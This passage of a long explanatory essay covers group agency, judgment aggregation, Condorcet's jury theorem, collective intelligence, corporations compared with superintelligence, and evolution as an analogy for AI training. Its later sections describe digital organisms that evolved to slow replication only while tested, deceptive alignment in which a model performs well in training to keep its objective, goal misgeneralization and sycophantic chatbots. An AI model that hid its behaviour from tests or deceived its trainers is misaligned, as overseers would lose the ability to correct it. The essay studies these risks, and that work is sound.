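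Kuipers denies that this makes a corporation a person. He thinks it is probably not conscious. It has no conscience, because it cannot feel guilt or shame, and no imagination except what its members supply.

Kuipers argues that a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, because Apple could not have fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 if the two had been the same agent. (Strictly, the board took away his operating role and he resigned some months later.) The example shows that Apple was not Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the managers and directors who defeated him. Kuipers replies that the struggle was both office politics and the way Apple made a decision, just as competition among neurons can end with one of them active. But the directors, unlike neurons, had their own opinions about who should run Apple. A convincing example would be a corporation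 doing something that its own decision-makers opposed.

### Profits that nobody maximised

Kuipers also claims that corporations evolve by Darwinian selection, and that this gives them a drive to survive and accumulate wealth. If so, a firm could have an aim that nobody chose.

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit, although managers cannot know in advance which decision will earn the most. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms can behave as the assumption predicts even if managers lack this knowledge. He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road. An observer who assumed that the drivers had planned their routes around petrol would predict this correctly, although none of them had. In the same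 way, firms that happen to do profitable things stay in business and the others close, so the survivors look as if they had calculated how to maximise profit.

Simon notes, however, that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one. Suppose bread sells for £2.00 a loaf and three bakeries make it for £2.10, £1.90 and £1.70. Only the first has to close. The second survives, though its costs are well above the third's, unless the third expands and pushes the price below £1.90. Selection therefore puts more pressure on firms where competition is fierce, and very little on a monopoly.

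Behaviour that looks like maximising is often weak evidence of it. Simon quotes the economist Gary Becker, who pointed out that people following many irrational decision rules would still buy less of a good when its price rose, because the price changes what they can afford. Gode and Sunder later showed something similar for whole markets, using traders who acted at random.

Gains from selection among firms are also hard to build on, because new firms copy successful ones poorly. Suppose the firms in an industry earn 5% on their capital on average, and those that survive a recession earn 8%. If the new firms that replace the failures copied the survivors perfectly, they would earn 8%, other things being equal. If they picked up only a third of the advantage, they would earn 6%. If they picked up none of it, they would earn 5%, and the next recession would have to select among them from scratch.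 Animal breeders express this as *R* = *h*²*S*, where *S* is the advantage of the selected parents, *h*² is the share of it that offspring inherit, and *R* is the gain in the next generation.

Nobody has a single figure for *h*² among firms, but there are reasons to think it is low. Economists usually treat the routine, an established way of doing a task, as the firm's counterpart to the gene. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, notes that routines, unlike genes, also pass between unrelated organisations and operate within structures that people have designed. Much of what makes a routine work may also be unwritten. If two carriers of the same class, in the same navy, cannot simply share a method for positioning aircraft, a new company will struggle to reproduce a rival's factory from the outside. Fast-food chains do copy their restaurants closely, but they rely on detailed manuals,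 inspections and simple products to do so.

Large firms also tend to last for decades, so they go through few rounds of selection. Most of the improvement in how firms work probably comes from people deliberately redesigning them or imitating a competitor, while selection removes many of the mistakes.

Companies fight to survive, and Weber's explanation is that the people inside them depend on the organisation for their living. This is simpler than Kuipers's explanation, which derives a survival drive from Darwinian selection, and it also covers government departments, which resist closure although they have no competitors. Kuipers is therefore too confident in his derivation.

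### Three directors and an unsafe plant

A corporation can act against the judgment of its own directors for a reason that has nothing to do with selection. Suppose a board of three agrees that it should repair a plant if, and only if, the plant is unsafe and the repair is affordable. The directors vote as follows:

| | The plant is unsafe | Repair is affordable | So we should repair |
|---|---|---|---|
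| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, a group that decides by majority vote can hold inconsistent views even though each member's views are consistent. For example, a board can find that a plant is unsafe and that it can afford the repair, yet vote against repairing it.

A cleverer voting rule would not help much, because the problem is general, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. They considered a function that takes every member's set of judgments and returns a set for the group, and showed that a few conditions on this function are logically incompatible (Mongin 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*). Informally, the function must work for any consistent opinions the members might hold, count all members equally, and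 decide every proposition in the same way, based only on the votes on that proposition. The group's judgments must also be consistent and settle every question.

The three directors show why this is impossible for a board of their size. If the rule treats all directors alike and all propositions alike, only the number of supporters can matter. Two directors support each of the statements "the plant is unsafe", "repair is affordable" and "we should not repair". If two supporters are enough, the board accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, it must reject all three, and so holds that the plant is safe, that repair is unaffordable, and that it should repair anyway.

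So the board has to give something up. It could require unanimity, but then it would decide nothing here. It could vote only on whether to repair the plant, but it would decide against repair and have no agreed reason to give a safety inspector. Or it could vote on the two premises and accept what follows from them, in which case it would repair the plant even though two of its three directors think it should not.

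A third premise makes the result more extreme. Suppose the directors must also vote on whether the repair would work, and each rejects a different one of the three premises. Every premise still passes by two votes to one, so the board repairs the plant even though no director thinks it should.

List and Pettit infer from cases like this that some groups are agents in their own right. A board that makes contracts and answers to courts cannot keep contradicting itself, and staying consistent gets harder over time. It may find in January that the plant is unsafe and in March that it can afford repairs, and its bank and insurer will rely on both findings. When the question of repair comes up in May, the board can stay consistent only by overruling its majority or retracting an earlier finding. If it stands by its earlier findings, the directors' views on the repair alone no longer determine the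 board's judgment about it.

Real directors have ways to avoid this outcome. Director B, who thinks the repair is too expensive, can foresee the result of the vote on the premises and claim to believe that the plant is safe. The board then rejects the premise that the plant is unsafe and doesn't order the repair. Directors also talk before they vote, and may change each other's minds. The dilemma proves that a group's decision can differ from the judgment of all its members, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

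### The objection that only people act

Many philosophers think this is a misleading way to describe people following a rule. Fourie summarises two of them. H. D. Lewis argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals can act or be responsible for an action, and that when we say a group acted, we are at best abbreviating a list of what its members did. Manuel Velasquez argued that actions always originate in a corporation's members, even if the corporation shapes what they intend. In his view, intentions in the full sense reside in a conscious mind, so a company has only "as-if" intentions, which we ascribe to it by analogy or for legal convenience.

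List and Pettit accept much of this. In *Group Agency* (2011), they hold that the members' attitudes and the group's organisation together determine everything the group thinks and does, with no separate group mind. But they claim that one cannot work out the group's view of a proposition from the members' views of that same proposition. According to Fourie, List adds that social scientists could not make sense of the behaviour of firms, courts and states without treating them as agents with goals.

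"Could not" is too strong, because someone who knew all nine votes in the table and the board's procedure could predict the repair without mentioning the board's beliefs, as Dennett's Martians could predict people from physics. But a bank or an inspector rarely knows the directors' private opinions. They have the minutes, which record that the plant is unsafe and that the repair is affordable, so they can correctly predict that the board will order the repair. A journalist who asked each director, "Should you repair the plant?", would predict the opposite. The minutes would still be the better guide if all three directors retired, as long as their successors felt bound by the minutes.

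Velasquez may well be right that a company has no conscious intentions. But a system can be goal-directed without them, so his objection matters more for assigning blame than for predicting what a company will do. If the board had left an unsafe plant running and somebody had died, there would still be just as much reason to ask what each director knew.

List and Pettit's argument depends on directors treating their earlier votes as binding. If they reopen a vote whenever they dislike what it implies, no one can predict from the minutes what the board will do, and the only way to find out is to ask the directors.

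## When do electorates, crowds and firms outperform their best member?

A board that votes on whether a plant is unsafe can be right or wrong, because the question is one of fact. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how often a majority will be right. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), he used the result to argue that a decision is more likely to be correct when more people take part.

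Condorcet's jury theorem applies to an odd number of voters who choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p*, above one half, of being right. Their errors are independent, so one voter's error makes another's no more or less likely. Under these conditions, a majority is more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows. If *p* is 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%.

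The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) adds voters two at a time, each with probability *p* of being right and *q* = 1 − *p* of being wrong. Two new voters can change the outcome only if it was decided by a single vote. They correct a wrong result if both are right, and overturn a right one if both are wrong. When they join a group of 2*m* + 1 voters, the probability of the first is proportional to *p*^(*m*+2) · *q*^(*m*+1), and the probability of the second to *p*^(*m*+1) · *q*^(*m*+2). Corrections are therefore *p*/*q* times as likely as errors, or 55 to 45 in this example. If *p* is 0.45, the ratio is reversed, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority vote among 101 people is then right only about 16% of the time, and among 1,001 people less than 0.1%.

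The theorem compares the majority with an ordinary voter, and beating the best voter is harder. It takes about 163 people who are right 55% of the time to match one expert who is right 90% of the time. If votes can have different weights, the most accurate rule gives each voter a weight of log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right and *q* the chance of being wrong. The expert's vote is then worth nearly eleven of the others, so a committee made up of her and eight of them should let her decide. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that, without weights that track competence, a large electorate is very unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions, judging before anything is known about the voters. Evidence that people are usually right about a certain kind of question could override that judgment.

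### When voters share their mistakes

Voters who read the same newspapers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose false stories mislead people on one question in five, so that each voter is right with probability 0.35 on those questions and 0.6 on the rest. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall, but the majority vote of a large electorate will be wrong on nearly all the questions where false stories mislead people.

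| Number of voters | Each right 55% of the time, independent errors | Each right 45% of the time, independent errors | Each right 55% of the time, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 78% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 80% |

With shared errors, no electorate, however large, is right more than 80% of the time. Correlated errors can even make the majority less accurate than the average voter, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes. Suppose everyone knows the answer to 40% of the questions and has a one-in-four chance of being right on each of the others. The average voter is again right 55% of the time, but the majority vote of a large electorate is right only 40% of the time.

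A majority can be more accurate when voters' errors offset each other. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Krishna Ladha with showing in 1992 that negative dependence between groups can have this effect, even when some voters are poorly informed. In an extreme case, three voters take turns being wrong, so each is right two times in three and the majority is always right. If the three voters were equally accurate but independent, the majority would be right only 74% of the time.

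The margin of a vote also affects how far to trust it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time in general, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. For a given *p*, this probability depends only on the difference between the two sides, so a vote of 501 to 499 would be no more convincing. (So close a vote among 1,000 such advisers would also be good evidence that they were not independent, or not right 70% of the time.)

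### Are some groups cleverer than others?

Condorcet's voters never need to talk to each other, but most groups at work do. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether some groups are better than others at mental tasks in general. In intelligence testing, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and factor analysis can summarise this tendency in a single score. Woolley and colleagues used the same method to calculate a score for groups, which they called *c*.

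In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation, and then played draughts against a computer. One factor, *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18%. A group's result at draughts had a correlation of 0.52 with its *c*, but only 0.18 with its members' average intelligence. A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people and a final architectural design task, gave similar results. Across both studies, *c* was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), but was only weakly correlated with average intelligence (0.15). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had a lower *c*.

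The first study had only 40 groups, too few to rule out a sizeable effect of individual intelligence. The correlation between *c* and the intelligence of the cleverest member was 0.27, which was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than 0.5.

Bates and Gupta reached the opposite conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people* (2016). They ran three studies with a total of 312 people in 106 groups in Britain and India, and each study used five group tasks. According to a summary of the paper, individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences in group performance.

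Two meta-analyses did not settle the dispute. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, *c*. How a group worked together predicted *c* best, followed by individual skill and the group's composition. Anita Woolley and Thomas Malone worked on both this paper and the 2010 experiments. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Across 857 groups, *c* correlated with performance on further tasks at 0.26, so it explained about 7% of the variation. The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06 in the smaller set of studies that measured it, though earlier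 meta-analyses of group performance had put it at 0.28.

The general factor may well be real, but its causes are unsettled. A later study, *High-performing teams*, found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women. All these experiments also compare groups with one another, so they can't show whether a group does better than its best member would alone, which depends heavily on the task.

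### Designing an aircraft and choosing a chess move

A company can divide the design of an airliner among thousands of people. The wing team and the landing gear team have to agree only on matters that affect both, such as the weight the gear must carry. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from an online encyclopaedia that covers AI alignment, uses aircraft design as its example of a task on which corporations far surpass any individual. Its contrasting example is the board game Go. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would probably have played Go little better than its strongest player could alone.

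Arbital also cites the chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against "the World" in 1999. Anyone could vote online for the World's next move, and the move with the most votes was played. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Four teenage experts recommended moves to the voters. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that 90 to 95% of voters saw only these recommendations, while a core of 10 to 20 analysts worked together on an online bulletin board.

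Kasparov won after 62 moves, which fits Arbital's view that groups gain little on such tasks. But Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World* presents the game as a triumph of collaboration. No member of the World team was as strong as Kasparov, yet he said he often couldn't tell who was winning, even though he could read much of his opponents' discussion. Nielsen gives much of the credit to one of the four experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She collected the best analysis in a public tree of moves and replies, so people didn't waste time on lines others had already refuted. The World played every move she recommended from move 10 to move 50. An earlier World team that lacked such coordination had lost badly to former champion Anatoly Karpov.

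Nielsen's reading fits the game better. People can divide chess analysis to some extent, with one person studying a queen move while another studies a king move. Marko and Haworth report later analysis suggesting that the World could still have drawn at move 54. A chess player commenting on Nielsen's essay pointed out that the format also helped. With a day for each move, the World's players could move pieces around on a board, which reduced Kasparov's advantage in calculating in his head. Even so, the World at best came close to matching the strongest human player, whereas an airliner is far beyond what the best engineer could design alone.

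The World struggled most when it had to settle on a single move. At move 51, an inferior move narrowly won the vote, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. At move 52, two of the experts disagreed with Krush. Their choice won by a small margin and probably weakened the World's position decisively. By move 58, the World was already losing in theory. An email failure then delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

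### What extra workers cannot speed up

Some jobs contain steps that must be done in sequence. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that such steps limit how much a computer gains from extra processors, and the same arithmetic applies to people. If a share *s* of the job must be done in sequence and *n* workers split the rest evenly, they finish 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as one worker.

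Suppose a job would take one person 100 days and a tenth of it must be done in sequence. Ten people need 10 days for the sequential part and 9 for the rest, or 19 in all. A hundred people need 10.9 days. However many people join, the job takes at least 10 days, so it can never go more than ten times faster. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, overestimates how much human groups can speed up, because it leaves out the time they spend telling each other what they have done.

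A group can finish many jobs per day even if it takes a long time over each. A large insurer may settle thousands of claims a day, yet take a month to answer an unusual letter because the letter has to pass from one desk to the next.

### What kind of superintelligence could a corporation be?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together perform far better than any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

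AISafety.info, a website that introduces people to AI risk, argues that corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, although Bostrom's definition excludes every existing company. They lack speed, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack quality of thought. AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. That is plausible, but Einstein needed other people too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that he could not have derived the theory if he had had to farm or hunt for his food.

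Arbital argues that corporations often forecast poorly. A company's share price may fall as soon as it does something foolish, because investors see a mistake its managers missed. Internal prediction markets might help, but very few companies have them, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Nobody knows how to pool people's judgment about strategy as well as prediction markets pool forecasts, and Arbital concludes that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Corporations also think no faster than the people in them and cannot redesign those people's brains. When they try to improve how they think, they tend to produce more internal regulations.

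These claims about strategy and self-improvement are plausible, but Arbital supports them with examples rather than measurements. It also understates companies' ability to improve their tools. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The firm's staff could not have beaten him by discussing each move, but they could divide up the work of building a program that did. So whether a group can divide a task may depend on how much time it has and which tools it can make.

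A company could in principle solve every problem by building a superintelligence first, which complicates any comparison between corporations and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the human side. Their informal standard for superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The system should also need only about a tenth of the experts' time.

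### Ideas that nobody in the group can have

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues that groups are also limited by the ideas their members can come up with. When a task is hard to split up, such as thinking of a strategy, a group can ask everyone for an idea and choose the best. That usually beats relying on one person, but the group will never choose an idea that none of its members could think of.

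The gains also shrink quickly as the group grows. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best idea from 10 people will average about 131, from 100 people about 150, and from 1,000 people about 165. All eight billion people on Earth would reach only about 228. Even these figures are too optimistic, because people often have the same ideas and the group has to recognise the best one. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee looked like a mistake to a professional commentator but turned out to be excellent. If someone on a human team had suggested it, the team would almost certainly have rejected it.

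Miles's limit holds for a single round of suggestions, but groups also build on earlier ideas. Each step from the steam pump to the modern jet engine was within some engineer's ability, but no single engineer could have taken them all. Groups can also test ideas they don't understand, as when a clinical trial shows that a drug works before anyone knows why. Miles's argument is therefore strongest where a group gets only one attempt or where a trial would be too expensive or destructive, as with a merger or a war.

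### Would groups of AI systems have the same limits?

Several of these limits exist because companies consist of people. Genewein and colleagues argue that large groups of AI systems, each roughly as capable as a median human, could be one route to superintelligence. Such a group could run on faster computers, which would speed up even the steps that must happen in sequence. If AI workers did every step of the 100-day job ten times faster, the minimum time would fall from ten days to one. Faster computers would not shorten the wait for a chemical reaction, and Genewein and colleagues expect physical experiments to slow AI research for this reason.

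A company can't copy its best engineer, but it could copy an AI system, along with everything the system had learned, as many times as it had computers to run it. The copies could also share new experience directly. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of managers.

Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. If a thousand copies of one system all misread a question in the same way, their combined vote is no better than a single vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* cites *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a 2026 paper on panels of language models (AI systems trained on text). Giving the copies different instructions or information might make their errors less alike, but Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical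 systems can gain this way. They write that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, and that the groups' gains often come from working in parallel.

Their suggestion that a group's abilities might grow in proportion to its size, or faster, is also a conjecture. It is most plausible for work that divides well. For other work, Amdahl's law and shared errors are reasons to doubt it. But Genewein and colleagues also imagine millions or billions of human-level systems running orders of magnitude faster than today, and they find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. They are probably right about speed and quantity of work.

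Quality is much less certain. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. They doubt, for example, that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. But they suggest that a large group might become superintelligent even if no single system could overcome this limit. Miles's argument applies here too, since a million copies of the pre-Newtonian model would all lack the same concepts. To do better than one copy, they would probably have to run experiments and learn from the results.

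## How does evolution design without foresight, and what does that suggest about trained AI?

A group that lacks a concept can still make progress by trying things out and keeping what works. Natural selection works only this way. It needs individuals that vary, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that affect how many offspring an individual leaves. In Manchester, for example, dark peppered moths were rare in 1848, but factory soot blackened the tree trunks, and birds then found pale moths more easily. Dark moths became more likely to survive and have offspring, which were mostly dark too, and by 1895 about 98% of the moths were dark.

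Many rounds of selection can build an organ. In *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994), Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger modelled how a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could become an eye with a lens, like a fish's. The change took 1,829 steps, each of which altered some part by 1% and made the image slightly sharper. Even with deliberately unfavourable assumptions, they estimated that it would take fewer than 400,000 generations. The sequence requires no foresight, because each step only has to improve on the one before.

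### The arithmetic of a small advantage

Suppose 1% of a large population carries a variant that leaves 5% more offspring than the alternative, and that each offspring copies a single parent exactly, as bacteria nearly do. The odds of the variant are then 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies them by 1.05. The variant reaches 50% when 1.05^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. That takes about two days for bacteria that divide every half hour, and about 2,350 years for a species with generations as long as ours.

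The variant takes another 94 generations to go from 50% to 99%. The two halves take equally long because the logarithm of the odds grows by the same amount, about 0.049, every generation. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) calls log-odds the natural coordinates for this process.

Biologists call the general rule the replicator equation. Marc Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), both point out that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has the same form:

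| | Natural selection | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|
| What competes | Variants | Hypotheses |
| Start with | The variant's share | The hypothesis's probability |
| Multiply by | Its fitness (average number of offspring) | How probable it makes the evidence |
| Divide by | Average fitness in the population | Average probability of the evidence |

Suppose a coin has a 1% chance of being biased to land heads 52.5% of the time, and is otherwise fair. Each head multiplies the odds of bias by 1.05, and each tail multiplies them by 0.95, much as a bad year might reduce the ratio of a variant to its rivals. After 94 heads in a row, the odds would be about even.

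A sensible person would by then suspect a coin with two heads. The calculation can't, because it only shifts probability among the hypotheses it started with. Selection, too, only changes the shares of variants that already exist. Mutation adds new ones, which has no counterpart in Bayes' rule. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) credits Akyıldız's *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) with showing that the replicator equation with mutation can't be written as a Bayesian update.

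A variant's fitness can also depend on how common it is. A harmless fly that looks like a wasp is safer while such flies are rare, because birds that often eat them stop avoiding the pattern. Bayesian updating has no such dependence, since a coin's chance of landing heads doesn't change with how many people think it is biased. Harper therefore treats Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation.

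The shared equation proves little by itself. If one savings account grows 5% faster than the rest, its share of all the money follows the same equation, but nobody would say the account is learning. A better reason to say that evolution learns is that surviving variants carry information about their surroundings, as the colour of Manchester's moths reflected the colour of its trees.

### Bad luck and blind spots

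The figure of 94 generations is for a variant that many individuals already carry. A new mutation starts with a single carrier, and most beneficial mutations disappear by chance. Suppose the number of offspring varies randomly (following a Poisson distribution), with an average of 1 for ordinary individuals and 1 + *s* for carriers. With *s* = 0.05, the first carrier has no offspring 35% of the time.

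Let *p* be the probability that the carrier's line never dies out. The line dies out only if every offspring's line does, which gives 1 − *p* = e^(−(1+*s*)*p*). For small *s*, *p* is about 2*s*, as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane found in 1927. Here *p* is a little over 9%, so on average the same mutation has to arise about eleven times before it takes hold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave similar figures in a 2007 essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading, and if it does, it needs an average of 768 generations to take over a population of 100,000. He saw evolution as a very poor designer that still gets results.

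Natural selection also can't favour a worse design now for the sake of a better one later, because it depends only on how well individuals reproduce today. In vertebrates, including humans, nerve fibres run in front of the eye's light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's fibres run behind the cells, so it has no blind spot. An engineer could copy the octopus's arrangement, but if vertebrate eyes evolved towards it gradually, many of the intermediate eyes would probably see worse than present ones.

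A structure can acquire a use unrelated to its origin. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) mentions a leading theory that feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped birds to fly.

### Creatures that fell over and organisms that played dead

Most of Lehman and colleagues' paper is about evolution inside computers. Researchers make randomly changed copies of a program or design, then either keep the copies that score best on some measure or let all the copies compete for resources such as computer time.

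In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

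Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused to measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. When Ofria gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so many of them passed. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

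These organisms were short programs with no idea of Ofria or a test. His rule spared the mutants that happened to slow down during the test, so behaviour that looks like deception evolved without anything that represented deception. Still, someone who ascribed beliefs and wants to the organisms, as Dennett recommended, would have predicted their behaviour fairly well by saying that they hid their speed from Ofria.

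The collection cannot show how common such results are, because its editors chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as "greatest hits". They suspect, though, that the most common surprise in their field is a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for.

### People who do not want what evolution selected for

Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet hardly anyone's main goal is to leave as many descendants as possible. People use contraception, and few men are eager to donate to sperm banks. Yudkowsky's explanation, in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), is that organisms carry out the adaptations that helped their ancestors reproduce, even when those adaptations no longer help.

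AI training is also a search for whatever performs well. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, and a large model has billions of them or more. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a computer works out which way to change each weight to improve the network's score on a batch of examples, then adjusts all the weights slightly. These adjustments depend only on the score, and no step checks what the network is aiming for, if anything.

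Evan Hubinger and colleagues turned this comparison into a theory in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They asked what happens if training produces a "mesa-optimiser", a network that itself searches through possible actions for one that does well by some internal objective. They regarded humans as evolution's mesa-optimisers. The internal objective may differ from the one used in training, and "inner alignment" is the problem of making the two match. A network that has only learned useful habits is not a mesa-optimiser, even if it behaves as though it has a goal, because the theory requires the goal to be represented inside the system.

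Hubinger and colleagues also described "deceptive alignment", in which a system understands that it is in training and performs well so that training will not change its objective. Human evolution has no precedent for this, because our ancestors did not know that selection was acting on them.

The argument is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's main claim is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the book's online supplement, gives two reasons why such a system would probably have goals that nobody intended.

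One reason is that crude drives are easier to produce than an understanding of the real objective. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to do so. Hoarding them as part of a plan to have descendants would require it to understand winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any brain could do that. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water, but ignore leaks that researchers have made silent. Humans evolved a liking for sweetness instead of a concept of nutrition, which worked well until they became clever enough to make sweets.

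The other reason is that training examples may fit several goals equally well. A chatbot that tries to help users and one that tries to get them to say it helped will usually get the same score. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots' habit of flattering people shows that training tends to produce the second goal.

This second reason does not depend on evolution, and researchers have demonstrated the problem in a simple AI system. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end of the level.

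Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes that evolution failed with humans, arguing that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's own measure. Humans are certainly numerous, but selection depends on relative shares, so a variant with a 5% advantage would take over a shrinking population as surely as a growing one. The size of the human population is also weak evidence about what people want. Birth rates are now below replacement level in more than half of the world's countries, largely because people who can choose to have small families often do. Cannell's better point is that a gap between what a system wants and what it was selected for need not be disastrous, since for most of human history the gap in humans did little harm to evolution's "objective".

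### Do genes correspond to an AI's weights?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the comparison between evolution and AI training matches up the wrong things. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he divides every learning system into three levels. The top level is the instructions that set up the learning, which are the genome in a person and the training code in an AI system. The middle level is where the system stores what it has learned, which is the connections between brain cells in a person and the weights in an AI system. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this knowledge to the current situation.

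Evolution changes the genome but does not pass on what a brain has learned, whereas gradient descent changes a model's weights directly. So, according to Pope, ancient and modern people are different learners, each trained from birth in its own surroundings, rather than one trained system in two environments. A child today likes ice cream because eating it is rewarding, which shows only that learners repeat what they are rewarded for. To predict whether an AI system that behaves well under supervision will also behave well without it, we would need examples of a single learner moving between settings.

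Some people expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly leap ahead of the methods for aligning it, much as human abilities leapt ahead of genetic change. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects this inference from human history, attributing the human leap to culture. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost at death. If people passed on even a ten-thousandth of it, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers do not throw away nearly all of their systems' learning, so Pope sees no similar gain for AI from starting to retain it. He does think that progress could speed up sharply for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

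Pope overstates the contrast with other animals, since young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers. But human culture preserves far more, so his explanation of the leap is still plausible.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that evolution must provide some evidence about AI. If human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years and people were consciously devoted to their genetic fitness, he argues, it would seem crazy not to feel more relaxed about AI, so what actually happened must be at least somewhat worrying. This is sound Bayesian reasoning, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many times more probable human history is if AI is hard to align than if it is easy. The more human evolution differs from AI training, the closer that ratio is to 1 and the weaker the evidence.

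Mowshowitz also finds Pope's account less comforting than Pope does. If people's values depend on the details of what they learn from and when, an AI system's values may depend just as much on the details of its training, which developers change with every new model.

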